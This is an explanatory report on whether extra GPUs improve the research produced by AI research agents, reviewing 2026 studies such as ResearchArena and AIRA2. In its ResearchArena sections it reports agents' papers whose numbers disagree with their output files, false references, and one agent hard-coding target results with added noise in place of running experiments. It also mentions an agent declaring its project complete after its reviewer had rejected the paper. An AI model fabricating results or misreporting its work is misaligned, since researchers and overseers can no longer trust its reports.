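# Compute as a bottleneck for AI research agents: do more GPUs improve the research they produce?

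## What research agents use compute for, and what a matched budget means

AI research agents are software systems, usually built around a large language model, that plan experiments, run them and report the results with little or no human help. They work mostly on machine learning, because experiments in that field are programs that an agent can write and run, and whose results it can read. Most of these programs train or test a neural network, and they run on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. This kind of computation is called "compute". It is expensive, so anyone who wants better research from an agent has to ask whether more compute would help or whether something else limits the agent.

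This question is hard to test because "more GPUs" and "better research" can each mean several things, and a comparison that equalises one resource often leaves another unequal.

### The research loop and its two bills

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, has one of the simplest loops. The agent edits a training script, trains a small language model for five minutes, checks how well the model predicts unseen text, and keeps the edit if the score improved. SkyPilot, an open-source project for launching computing jobs in the cloud, puts a typical cycle at half a minute to write the edit, five minutes to train, and half a minute to read the result and plan the next step.

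A fuller loop starts from a topic and ends in a paper. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, 2026) built one called ResearchArena and ran the off-the-shelf coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code through it. Each agent searches the literature for a gap and writes a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. It then plans the experiments (datasets, existing methods to compare against, statistical tests), writes and runs the code, analyses the output and drafts a manuscript. All three spent most of their working time on the experiment stage.

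Every step of such a loop uses inference compute, the computation that runs the agent's language model, usually counted in dollars or in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Only the experiment step uses experiment compute, the GPU time for the agent's training runs and tests. Experiment compute tends to cost far more. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four agents worked for 104 hours on improving a small language model. The GPU time cost about $10,800 at rental prices, and the agents' inference cost $1,074. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) describes a single run that used about $2 of tokens and held GPUs that would cost about $520 at cloud prices.

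The ratio depends on what the experiments are. In *EvalResearchBench* (2026), the agents design tests for other language models, so their experiments consist of sending questions to those models. The benchmark allows $100 for the agent's own inference and another $100 for testing.

AI companies face the same split on a larger scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that they track compute separately for experiments, internal inference by coding and research agents, training, and customer use. The same chips can often run either agents or experiments, so giving more of them to inference leaves fewer for experiments.

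More thinking can also replace some experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) rates an AI researcher by its compute multiplier, which is how many times more experiment compute a reference researcher would need to reach the same result. The benchmark ran Anthropic's model Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth set-up, the model could not go idle until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the running experiment had finished. The multiplier rose with the number of tokens. Some agents that appear to need more GPUs may therefore need to think more about the results they already have. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, an equation linking inputs to output.

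### When a second GPU changes nothing

The binding constraint on research is the input that would raise output most if you added more of it and kept everything else fixed. Suppose an agent needs 30 minutes to think up a useful experiment and 90 minutes to run it on one GPU. It must see the result before it can think up the next experiment, and it cannot split an experiment across two GPUs. It therefore completes one experiment every two hours, or 12 a day.

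With a second GPU, the agent would still finish 12 experiments a day, because it never has more than one useful experiment ready to run. A single GPU of twice the speed would cut the cycle to 75 minutes and raise the total to 19. The number of GPUs does limit an agent that can think up two independent experiments in each half hour. That agent would finish 24 a day on two GPUs, but at most 16 on one, even if the GPU ran nonstop.

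Queues are a poor guide to which case applies. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that runs over a thousand agent sessions at once. Early on, about five calls were waiting for every GPU, even though the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time. Each call locked its GPU while a CPU compiled the code and while a command shell took 12 to 15 seconds to start. The engineers moved compilation outside the lock, sped up the shell and made a few other changes, and the system then evaluated 3.6 times as many candidates per hour on the same GPUs. Because the changes were introduced together, it isn't known how much each one contributed.

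### Three things "more GPUs" can mean

Someone who asks whether an agent would do better with more GPUs may mean more GPUs for the same number of hours, the same GPU-hours spread over more GPUs, or faster GPUs for the same money. (A GPU-hour is one GPU held for one hour, busy or idle.) These questions can have different answers. Suppose every experiment takes one hour on one GPU and the agent's thinking takes no time.

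| Hardware | Total compute | Experiments | Wait for the last result | Points at which earlier results can guide the next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU for 24 hours | 24 GPU-hours | 24 | 24 hours | 23 |
| 8 GPUs for 3 hours | 24 GPU-hours | 24 | 3 hours | 2 |
| 8 GPUs for 24 hours | 192 GPU-hours | 192 | 24 hours | 23 |

An agent with eight GPUs for a day has eight times the compute of an agent with one, and just as many chances to learn from its results. If its research is better, the extra compute may be the whole explanation. Eight GPUs for three hours cost the same as one GPU for a day and finish 21 hours sooner. But if each experiment takes one GPU an hour, the agent has to choose its first eight experiments before seeing any results, and it can change course only twice.

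A GPU that is three times as fast and costs three times as much per hour would run the same 24 experiments in eight hours for the same money. The experiments would still run one after another, so the agent would keep all 23 chances to change course between them. Several GPUs can work like one fast GPU if the agent splits each training run across them, but not every experiment can be split efficiently.

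Fewer decision points don't necessarily make the research worse. When SkyPilot gave Claude Code 16 GPUs for the autoresearch task, the agent began running 10 to 13 experiments at a time. It tested six model widths in one wave, saw the trend and settled on a much wider model. An agent that tested one width at a time might have seen no effect at the first step and moved on. SkyPilot has a product to promote, and its one-GPU baseline is simulated, but the mechanism is plausible.

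Its headline comparison also depends on whether compute is measured in elapsed time or GPU-hours. The 16 GPUs took about 8 hours to reach a score that the simulated single GPU needed about 72 hours to reach, so they were about nine times faster. However, they used more GPU-hours, about 128 compared with 72.

Part of that loss is overhead, because all of an agent's GPUs sit idle while it deliberates between waves. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) varied only the number of GPUs given to a team of agents on a similar training task. The time per experiment fell from 9.7 minutes with one GPU to 4.4 minutes with four. Four times the hardware gave only a 2.2-fold speed-up because the agents' reasoning and file handling took as long as before.

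When each experiment lasts a fixed number of minutes, a faster GPU can improve the score even if the settings stay the same. Three of SkyPilot's 16 GPUs were a newer type that completed about 9% more training steps in each five-minute experiment. Identical settings scored about 0.005 better on those three, which is about a sixth of the 0.029 improvement from the agent's entire search. A faster GPU may help much less with open-ended papers. Zhang and colleagues saw no consistent improvement when they moved Codex from an older GPU to H100s.

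### A matched budget has to name its resource

A matched budget gives both sides of a comparison the same amount of a stated resource, such as hours, GPU-hours, tokens or dollars. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that without a matched budget, nobody can tell whether the method or the amount of resources used produced the result. The outcome can still depend on which resource the experimenters chose to match.

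*LLM-IDEA* (2026) compared a team of five agents with a single agent at recovering a hidden force law in a simulated universe. Given equal time, the team made many more model calls and got further on all eight trials, though a different scoring rule removed its lead. When both sides were limited to the same number of calls, they tied at 15 calls, and the team had a smaller lead at 40 than it had at equal time.

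Model calls are also an imprecise unit of compute. *The Weight of Teamwork* (2026) notes that the same number of calls can differ in tokens and running time. It allots 50 calls to each problem and divides them into one line of 50, two of 25, five of 10 or ten of 5, which is the same choice between depth and breadth that the GPU table shows.

Measuring budgets in dollars makes different resources comparable, but it ties the result to a price list. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, compared teams running a small model with single agents running a much stronger one, GPT-5.6-sol. At equal cost, the teams won on four of eight tasks. The study also matched agent-hours, and on one machine-learning task, adding a second agent helped more than giving one agent twice as long. A single agent's average score rose from 52.0 after 6 hours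 to 52.7 after 12, while two agents that worked for 6 hours each and shared notes raised the average by 5.4 points. The resource in this comparison was agents' working time rather than GPUs for experiments.

Experimenters also have to assign the compute budget themselves, rather than just observe how much of it each agent uses. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) held the agent and its model fixed across 312 runs and found that runs which used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. This correlation doesn't establish that more compute raised the scores, because an agent whose search is already going well may keep running longer and so use more compute.

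### How to score the research

The easiest measure to use is an automatic task score, such as the prediction error in autoresearch or accuracy on held-back test data. It doesn't depend on a judge's opinion and can detect very small gains. But someone has to choose the question in advance, so the score leaves out a large part of what researchers do.

A quick way to evaluate papers is to review only the manuscript. Zhang and colleagues used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that scores papers on the 0-to-10 scale of the machine-learning conference ICLR. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, slightly above the weighted average of 5.42 for human submissions. These scores are weak evidence of quality because the reviewer barely distinguishes good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers scored accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones, while the AI reviewer scored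 the same accepted papers only 0.25 points higher.

Artifact-aware review lets the judge see the code and logs as well as the paper. In ResearchArena, three AI agents reviewed every paper this way, with read-only access to the files. Average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. Some papers contained numbers that did not match the agents' own output files, which a reader who sees only the manuscript could not notice.

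Human preference is the remaining option. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two language-processing researchers ranked research proposals on ten topics they knew well, without knowing which method had produced each one. The study converted the rankings into pairwise preferences and compared them with the verdicts of AI judges. Experts can weigh significance and feasibility, which no automatic score captures. But two experts and ten topics are a small sample, and proposals are judged before any experiment has tested them.

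Whether an agent appears to do better on topics that need GPUs can depend on what the reviewer sees. The manuscript-only reviewer scored Codex 0.61 points higher on topics that need GPUs than on topics that need only CPUs, while the artifact-aware reviewer scored it 0.03 points lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents write more polished papers in well-established GPU fields such as computer vision, but that experiments in those fields are harder to carry out correctly. A scaling study that relied on manuscripts alone could therefore mistake more polished writing for a benefit of more compute.

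### What a fair scaling study holds fixed

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, set out the most explicit criteria. They divide a budget into six quantities: counts of deliberation, experiments, code repairs and reviews; human time; and total cost, which includes spending on models, computing, tools and people. The quantities stay separate because an hour of an expert's attention and a GPU-hour cannot replace each other.

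According to Yao and colleagues, a valid study declares its budget levels in advance and runs every level on the same tasks. It keeps the model family, tools, data and evaluation method the same throughout. The rules for when an agent stops and which failures it may retry also stay the same, because gains from a generous retry policy could otherwise be mistaken for gains from compute. Where possible, the judges do not know which budget produced the work. Yao and colleagues also do not assume that quality rises steadily with compute. A bigger budget may expose a mistake or allow a replication, but it may also lead to redundant search, or let the agent check the test score so many times that it ends up fitting the noise.

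They ask for uncertainty to be reported with every result, and a comparison in *AutoScientists* shows why. After 50 experiments each, the team of agents beat the single-agent autoresearch loop by 0.0013 on the training task, but by the study's estimate, differences of up to about 0.0015 could be due to chance.

*FML-bench* (2026) comes close to this standard, though it studies a different question. It ran six research agents on 18 tasks, three times each, with the same language model, the same type of GPU and the same limit of 100 steps, so that differences in score reflect the agents' search strategies. A study of compute would instead test one agent at several budgets.

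Yao and colleagues have not yet run such a study, and their list omits elapsed time and the number of GPUs. It therefore may not distinguish one GPU running for a day from eight running for three hours, since both can use the same total compute and complete the same number of experiments. A study of GPU numbers has to state the GPUs and the hours separately, and record which earlier results the agent had seen when it chose each experiment.

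## The same agent on one older GPU and on H100s

The closest thing to a hardware trial on open-ended research comes from ResearchArena, a system in which Zhang and colleagues had coding agents write whole papers. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, wrote 24 papers on a machine with one RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. It then wrote another 24 on the same topics with H100s, which are faster data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each. The average review score fell from 4.51 out of ten with the A6000 to 4.26 with the H100s, a result the paper reports under the heading "Compute is not the bottleneck".

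That heading is too strong. The rerun is fair evidence that better hardware did not greatly improve one agent's scores. It is much weaker evidence about why, because the paper does not make clear how many H100s the agent had or which budget stayed equal, and it does not report GPU utilization.

### How the agents produced 117 papers

Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with Moonshot AI's K2.5. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 computer-science topics, for a total of 39 papers per agent and 117 in all. Five of the topics, including compiler optimisation and causal learning, need only CPUs. For the eight that need a GPU, each agent had one A6000.

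The scaffold, the software around the model, is minimal. It gives the agent a short guideline for each stage, covering what to hand in and general research advice. The agent reviews its own ideas, experiments and draft, and can revise each up to three times. The agent is told its hardware and time limit at the start, so it can pick an idea that seems testable within those limits.

In the artifact-aware review, the three agents could give only even-numbered scores from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more means acceptance, 6 means revision, and anything lower means rejection. Two authors also inspected every paper and its files by hand. They concentrated on integrity because they could check it objectively by comparing the reported numbers with the output files.

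Claude Code's papers averaged 4.6, Codex's 4.5 and Kimi Code's 3.4. The best paper, a computer-vision study by Claude Code, averaged 6.0. Reviewers also graded nine aspects of each paper, and experimental rigour scored lowest. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a top venue.

They are probably right, but the acceptance mark of 8 is poor evidence for it. Human reviewers gave accepted ICLR papers an average of only 6.54, so most of those papers would also score below 8. The artifact-aware reviewers graded only the agents' papers, so we don't know how they would score a good human paper. The inspection by hand is better evidence because it found missing comparisons, tiny experiments and invented numbers, any of which can get a conference submission rejected.

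The three reviewers also differed a lot in how strictly they graded. Across the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average of 2.9, Claude Code 3.9 and Kimi Code 5.7, and only Kimi Code gave an 8. A strict reviewer does not bias a hardware comparison as long as the same three reviewers grade both sides. Favouritism was a smaller problem. Claude Code and Codex each gave their own papers their highest average scores, but Kimi Code rated both rivals' papers above its own.

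### The scores on eight topics

Each topic score in the rerun should be an average of nine grades, from three reviewers on three papers. The last column below shows the A6000 scores recalculated from the individual paper scores in the study's appendix.

| Topic | H100 | A6000, as listed | Difference | A6000, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for biology | 4.89 | 4.67 | +0.22 | 4.44 |
| Interpretability | 4.78 | 4.67 | +0.11 | 4.44 |
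| Computer vision | 4.33 | 4.33 | 0.00 | 4.44 |
| Natural language processing | 4.22 | 4.33 | −0.11 | 4.44 |
| Privacy in machine learning | 4.22 | 4.00 | +0.22 | 4.67 |
| Supervised representation learning | 4.22 | 4.67 | −0.45 | 4.89 |
| Generative models | 3.78 | 4.33 | −0.55 | 4.22 |
| Datasets and benchmarks | 3.67 | 4.67 | −1.00 | 4.44 |
| Average | 4.26 | 4.46 | −0.195 | 4.50 |

These differences are small compared with the steps of the scale. If one reviewer raises one paper's grade by one step, such as from 4 to 6, the topic's average rises by 2/9, or 0.22. The listed gains in biology and privacy are exactly that size. The average decline across all eight topics is equivalent to a net drop of about seven steps across 72 grades.

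The eight listed differences average −0.195, with a standard deviation of 0.43 and a standard error of about 0.15. For a sample of eight, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about −0.56 to +0.17. The scores are compatible with a small benefit from the H100s, no effect, or a loss of half a point. Much of the decline comes from the datasets and benchmarks topic, without which the average difference is −0.08. Zhang and colleagues label the decline "not significant" on their project page.

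The paper reports a slightly larger decline, −0.24, because its A6000 scores are inconsistent. The table's average row lists 4.50 for the A6000, but the eight topic scores above it average 4.46. Codex's individual papers on these topics average 4.50, so the error seems to be in the topic scores. For privacy, the table lists 4.00, but the three papers scored 5.33, 4.00 and 4.67, which average 4.67. Using the individual scores turns the small gain on privacy into a loss of about 0.45. It also reproduces the overall decline of −0.24, with a 95% interval of about −0.61 to +0.13.

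The 4.51 in the main text is the average of all 39 Codex papers, including 15 on topics that need no GPU. The right baseline for the H100 papers is 4.50, which makes almost no difference to the result.

Some of the averages also shouldn't be possible. Nine even numbers add up to an even number, but averages of 4.78, 4.33 and 3.67 would need totals of 43, 39 and 33. Either some reviewers gave odd scores or some reviews are missing. Missing reviews would matter because some reviewers score much more harshly than others. A typical Codex paper gets about 4 from Claude Code, 4 from Codex and nearly 6 from Kimi Code, so losing Kimi Code's review would lower that paper's average by almost 0.6.

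Correcting these errors would not reveal a large gain. With either set of A6000 scores, the top of the interval is below 0.22, the change one reviewer can cause by raising the score of one paper per topic by one step.

### One H100 or eight?

Zhang and colleagues give the number of H100s as one in the section on the experimental set-up, but as eight in the results section, the appendix and the caption of the score table. The second version of the paper still contains both figures. Eight seems more likely, since they use it wherever they discuss the results. On their project page, they say that they used H100s and kept all other settings the same, but they don't give the number.

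They also write that the H100 runs had a budget "matched to the A6000 runs", but they don't say which resource was matched. This omission matters a great deal if there were eight GPUs.

| What the H100 agent may have had | Compared with the A6000 agent | What a flat score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 for the same hours | The same GPU-hours on a faster chip with more memory | A faster chip does not help Codex much |
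| Eight H100s for the same hours | Eight times the GPU-hours, also on faster chips | Codex was not short of GPU time, or did not use the extra |
| Eight H100s for the same GPU-hours | One-eighth of the time | Codex did about as well in far less time |

If the hours were equal, Codex had at least eight times as much computation available, but its papers scored no better. That would be the strongest support for the claim that compute isn't the bottleneck, provided that Codex actually used the extra GPUs.

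If both setups used the same number of GPU-hours, the 0.2-point loss would mean nearly the opposite. A Codex run in the main study took 6.8 hours on average, including the time for reading, planning and writing, so a run on eight GPUs would have to finish in 51 minutes to use the same GPU-hours. If the agent lost only 0.2 points with that time limit, the extra hardware would have helped it a great deal, and the small loss might come from having less time to reason.

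Equal hours is the more natural reading, because the paper elsewhere describes the agent's resources as its "hardware and time budget" and the planning guideline also gives its example budget in hours. The logs of the H100 runs would show which reading is correct, but the release that Zhang and colleagues describe covers the main study's 117 papers, with their code and logs, and does not mention the 24 H100 papers.

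### Does experiment design explain the result?

Zhang and colleagues infer from the flat scores that Codex is limited by its ability to design experiments. Their inspection of the main study's papers gives them good reason to suspect this. They call a paper underpowered if it presents itself as a pilot study or tests its claim too narrowly, for example on one small dataset or with only one model size or random seed. A paper has a plan/execution mismatch if the agent left out something it had planned or described, such as a comparison with an existing method.

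| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments planned per attempt | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Underpowered, CPU topics | 13% | 40% | 67% |
| Underpowered, GPU topics | 33% | 42% | 92% |
| Plan/execution mismatch, all topics | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Results and settings both differ from the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Results, settings or both differ from the files | 72% | 13% | 100% |
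| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |

The paper's headline fabrication rates are 31%, 5% and 77%. According to the breakdown on Zhang and colleagues' project page, these count only papers whose results and experimental settings both disagree with the files. The rates are much higher if either kind of disagreement counts, and every Kimi Code paper has at least one. Some of these cases are milder than "fabrication" suggests, since a setting that differs between the text and the code may be an honest mistake. Similarly, most of the false references cite real papers but give the wrong authors or venue.

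Many of the worst failures have little to do with a shortage of GPUs. In one computer-vision paper, Kimi Code wrote target results into its program and added random variation to them to produce fake measurements instead of running the experiment. Codex was more honest but very cautious. One of its papers only tested a single ready-made vision model, without retraining it, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images, which is a light job for an A6000. All three agents also tended to compare their methods with old ones, even when their own literature reviews mentioned newer ones.

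On the GPU topics, with one A6000 each, Claude Code and Codex both averaged 4.50 and Kimi Code averaged 3.19. That 1.3-point gap between agents on identical hardware is several times larger than the change when Codex moved to H100s. Higher spending did not guarantee quality either. FARS, an automated research system from the company Analemma, cost roughly a hundred times as much per paper and still scored below Claude Code when reviewers saw only the manuscripts.

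But Codex is also the agent that better hardware was least likely to help. Its papers were underpowered about as often on CPU topics (6 of 15) as on GPU topics (10 of 24), which suggests that it keeps its experiments small whatever machine it has. Claude Code's papers were underpowered on 2 of 15 CPU topics and 8 of 24 GPU topics, and Kimi Code's on 10 of 15 and 22 of 24. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to the broader scope of GPU research. Broader experiments generally need more compute, so a shortage could be part of the explanation. They also list memory limits, which an H100 would ease, among the causes of failed GPU experiments. The counts are too small to prove anything, but they make Claude Code a more interesting agent to rerun than Codex. Its attempts averaged 13 hours, about twice as long as Codex's, and some took more than 40.

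The paper gives failure rates only for the main study. The most useful missing number is the share of H100 papers that were underpowered. If that share stayed near 42% with eight times the GPU-hours, there would be a strong case that poor experiment design was to blame. If it fell while the scores stayed flat, Codex would have run better experiments that the reviewers did not reward.

#### Codex may have left the extra GPUs idle

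The guidelines tell agents to find out how many GPUs they have and to run independent experiments at the same time, but an agent can only run the experiments it has planned. Codex planned 5.7 per attempt in the main study. If it planned as few for eight H100s and ran them all at once, each on its own GPU, at least two GPUs would have been idle on average. Some experiments also have to wait for others, because the guidelines schedule the tests that remove one component at a time for after the main method works. But one planned experiment can contain several training runs, so the number of planned experiments is only a rough guide to how many GPUs an agent could use.

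The planning guideline also gives an agent little reason to expand a small plan. Its worked example has nine half-hour experiments and a budget of eight hours. Eight GPUs finish them in two batches, which take one hour in total. According to the guideline, this leaves plenty of room for charts and analysis. A single GPU would take four and a half hours, which also fits the budget. An agent must simplify a plan that is too long, but it has no instruction to add datasets or repeat runs when hours are left over.

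The guidelines' advice on random seeds may also discourage agents from repeating runs. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, and researchers repeat runs with different seeds to find out how much of a result is luck. The guidelines repeatedly specify "a fixed random seed", which an agent could easily take to mean just one. The human inspectors counted a single seed as a sign of an underpowered experiment. Some of the agents' apparent weakness may therefore come from their instructions, and better instructions might also help them make better use of extra GPUs.

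#### The H100 papers had different ideas

In the rerun, Codex started again from the topic and chose new ideas, with information about its hardware, rather than repeating the original experiments on faster machines. In the main study it seems to have chosen modest projects. One biology paper has "Low-Compute Benchmark" in its title, and another paper is a pilot with 12 test items. With H100s it may have tried something more ambitious and finished less of it. The topic averages are somewhat more spread out on the H100s (3.67 to 4.89) than the recalculated ones on the A6000 (4.22 to 4.89). That would fit a mixture of successes and failures at harder projects, but it could also be due to chance or the missing reviews.

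Letting the agent choose an idea to suit its hardware makes the comparison realistic, since that choice is part of research. It also adds a lot of noise, because three papers per topic are too few to average out good and bad ideas. A more sensitive test would have the agent carry out the same fixed plan on both machines, with a plan too large for a single A6000. Zhang and colleagues could then see whether the hardware improves the execution, separately from its effect on the choice of question.

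#### The reviewers may not notice better experiments

Of Codex's 24 A6000 papers on GPU topics, 22 had an average score of either 4.00 or 4.67. Reviewers who give nearly every paper from an agent the same few scores will miss modest improvements. They can detect some differences in quality, since they gave Kimi Code clearly lower scores. But they gave Claude Code and Codex the same average on GPU topics, even though Claude Code planned almost twice as many experiments and had fewer underpowered papers. Claude Code may have gained credit for the additional work and then lost it for the many mismatches between its papers and the files, but a single overall score can't show the two effects separately.

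The reviewers also treated an honest negative result as a strength, which Zhang and colleagues think human reviewers would not do. A small, honest pilot study could therefore score about as well as a larger experiment. Scores from the manuscript-only reviewer also fell on the H100s, but this adds little evidence because that reviewer judges quality poorly.

#### Newer models may behave differently

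The rerun tested one agent with one model, and all three developers have since released stronger models. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has run research tests on 18 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. A more capable model might plan experiments that need eight GPUs, or reach the same conclusion with fewer experiments.

Newer agents may differ in how much of their budget they use. According to the trade publication R&D World, a later study gave AI research agents a budget of $3,000. Two runs ended with less than half of it spent, and one of those agents declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol spent the full amount in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours it could not use. The H100 result comes from an agent that planned about six experiments per paper, so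 it may not hold for an agent that spends its whole budget.

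## Adding GPUs on tasks with an automatic score

Extra GPUs can help when a program scores every attempt. The most detailed evidence comes from *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper that tested a research agent of the same name on 30 Kaggle machine-learning competitions. After 24 hours, the agent's average place on the human leaderboards was the 57th percentile with one GPU, the 71st with four and the 72nd with eight. Most of that gain came from the first three extra GPUs, and the next four added almost nothing. The gain also depended on the agent's parallel workers sharing their results and on reliable scores to guide the search.

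### How AIRA2 divides the work

AIRA2 keeps all the solutions it has tried, with their scores, in a shared population. Each GPU belongs to one worker, a language-model agent that can write and run code. When a worker is free, a controlling program picks an earlier solution for it to improve or, 15% of the time, picks two for it to combine. The program picks higher-scoring solutions more often. In a population of ten, it picks the best one 45% of the time and the second-best 27%.

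The worker studies the code, runs small tests, fixes errors and submits a new solution. The program scores the solution, adds it to the population and gives the worker its next job. No worker waits for the others, so one long training run does not leave the other seven GPUs idle.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues call their scoring method hidden consistent evaluation. Before the search starts, they split each competition's labelled data once. Workers get 80%, with the answers, to train their models. The controlling program scores each solution on another 10%, and the workers see only the score. When time runs out, the program uses the last 10% to choose which solution to enter. Kaggle's test data, which is not used in the search, determines the final rank.

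Each extra GPU comes with an extra worker, which also adds inference compute, CPU cores and memory. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding whole workers. A single agent given seven more GPUs might gain less.

### One, four and eight GPUs

The table gives average percentile ranks (100 is the top of the leaderboard), plus or minus one standard error. Every row except the last uses Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

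| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 ± 3.9 | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 63.5 ± 3.8 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 ± 3.6 | 71.2 ± 3.4 | 76.5 ± 3.4 |
| 8 GPUs | 59.9 ± 3.6 | 71.8 ± 3.5 | 76.0 ± 3.4 |
| 8 GPUs, no shared results | 54.7 ± 3.6 | 64.0 ± 3.5 | 65.2 ± 3.5 |
| 8 GPUs, agents score themselves | 43.4 ± 3.8 | 56.8 ± 4.2 | 56.3 ± 4.3 |
| 8 GPUs, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 ± 3.5 | 81.5 ± 3.2 | 83.1 ± 3.2 |

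The plan was to run each set-up three times on each competition, for 90 runs per set-up. The published medal rates imply 85 runs for the set-up without shared results and 101 for the one with self-scoring, so those two rows may cover a slightly different mix of competitions.

At 24 hours, the gap between one GPU and eight is 15 points. If the two averages were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap between four GPUs and eight is 0.6 points, with a similar standard error, so there is no measurable benefit from the last four GPUs, though a real gain or loss of several points is possible. These standard errors probably overstate the uncertainty, because every set-up faced the same competitions and the errors include differences in difficulty between them. Comparing the set-ups competition by competition would give a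 more precise estimate.

The scores for individual competitions suggest why the gains fade. With eight GPUs, the agent was already at or above the 95th percentile in 13 of the 30 competitions after 24 hours, so it had little room to improve. In six others, it stayed below the 40th percentile throughout, and its rank moved by less than five points between 3 hours and 72, even though GPU-hours rose 24-fold. Something other than compute must have held the agent back in those six.

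Using a better model raised the score more than going from four GPUs to eight, but less than going from one to four. Switching from Gemini 3.0 to Gemini 3.1 raised the 24-hour score on eight GPUs from 71.8 to 81.5, and the newer model did as well in 3 hours as the older one did in 24. In a competition to outline organs in medical scans, the older model reached only the 33rd percentile after 72 hours, while the newer one reached the 61st after 3 hours.

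Some of this improvement may come from memorization. Winning Kaggle solutions are often public, and a newer model may have seen more of them in training. Hambardzumyan and colleagues raise the same concern about adding compute, since a longer search gives a model more chances to recall a known solution.

More compute can partly make up for weaker workers. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced the interactive workers with single language-model calls, the score on eight GPUs was 5.5 points lower after 3 hours but only 2.3 points lower after 72 hours. The simpler workers could not debug their own code as they went, but a long enough search fixed many of the same mistakes.

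### The same GPU-hours, split differently

AIRA2 scored 59.9 on eight GPUs for 3 hours and 56.8 on one GPU for 24 hours, a gap of 3.1 points with the same 24 GPU-hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that the gap grows to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144. They think that eight workers build a more varied population early, which makes the search less likely to get stuck on one approach.

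The 3.1-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 5. The two larger gaps are at budgets that one GPU would need 96 and 144 hours to use, but the runs lasted 72 hours, and the paper doesn't explain where the longer results come from. The scores for individual competitions average 68.8 for eight GPUs after 12 hours (96 GPU-hours), which is 5.3 points above the one-GPU score of 63.5 at 72 hours. That difference is almost exactly the published gap, so the comparison seems to have held the one-GPU score at its 72-hour level. This would exaggerate the advantage of eight GPUs, because the single GPU was still improving when its runs ended.

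AIRA2 is also a weak one-GPU agent. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list published results for other agents, including FM-Agent 2.0, which scored 69.6 in 24 hours with one GPU and the same Gemini 3.0 model. That is 13 points above AIRA2 on one GPU and about 2 below AIRA2 on eight. CobraAgent, also on one GPU, scored 72.7 in 24 hours with a mix of Gemini 3.1 models, slightly more than AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 scored on eight GPUs in three hours. The other teams' hardware may have differed, and AIRA2 set aside a fifth of its training data for scoring. Still, much of the benefit of AIRA2's extra GPUs may come from a design that suits many workers. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that this design may not be the best choice for a single GPU.

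### A formula for GPUs and hours

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted an equation to the Gemini 3.0 results from one, two, four and eight GPUs. It gives the percentile rank P for N GPUs and t hours:

P(N, t) = 100 × g / (g + 1)

g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

Because of the logarithms, each additional GPU or hour raises P less than the one before, and the first line keeps P below 100. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithms, but the constants match the data only with base 10. For eight GPUs and 3 hours, the two logarithms are 0.949 and 1.600, so g is 1.478 and P is 59.6. For one GPU and 24 hours, they are 1.807 and 0.767, so g is 1.349 and P is 57.4. Natural logarithms would give P values of 89 and 88, far above the measured scores.

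| How to spend 24 GPU-hours | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU for 24 hours | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| 2 GPUs for 12 hours | 60.2 | |
| 4 GPUs for 6 hours | 61.0 | |
| 8 GPUs for 3 hours | 59.6 | 59.9 |
| 24 GPUs for 1 hour | 53.0 | |

The best number of GPUs for a budget of C GPU-hours is the square root of 2.631C/4.854, rounded to a whole number. For 24 GPU-hours, this gives four. With four times the budget, it is best to use about twice as many GPUs for about twice as long. The exact number matters little near the optimum, where the first four rows of the table differ by less than four points.

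The equation explains 98% of the variation in the data it was fitted to, but it overestimates the gain from going from four GPUs to eight. It predicts that the 24-hour score would rise from 69.7 to 73.8 and the 72-hour score from 74.4 to 78.0, but the measured scores hardly changed. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose an equation in which enough GPUs always bring the score close to 100, so it cannot represent a plateau at 76. It summarizes the results for one to eight GPUs reasonably well but is a poor basis for predicting the score with 80.

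They also tested whether the formula works for a new model. They kept the constant for the number of GPUs at 4.854, refitted the other two constants to Gemini 3.1 runs with one and two GPUs, and then predicted the scores of runs with eight. The typical error was 3.6 points. The prediction is much worse for short runs. For eight GPUs at 3 hours, it is about 62, but the measured score was 71.7.

### Why eight separate searches stall

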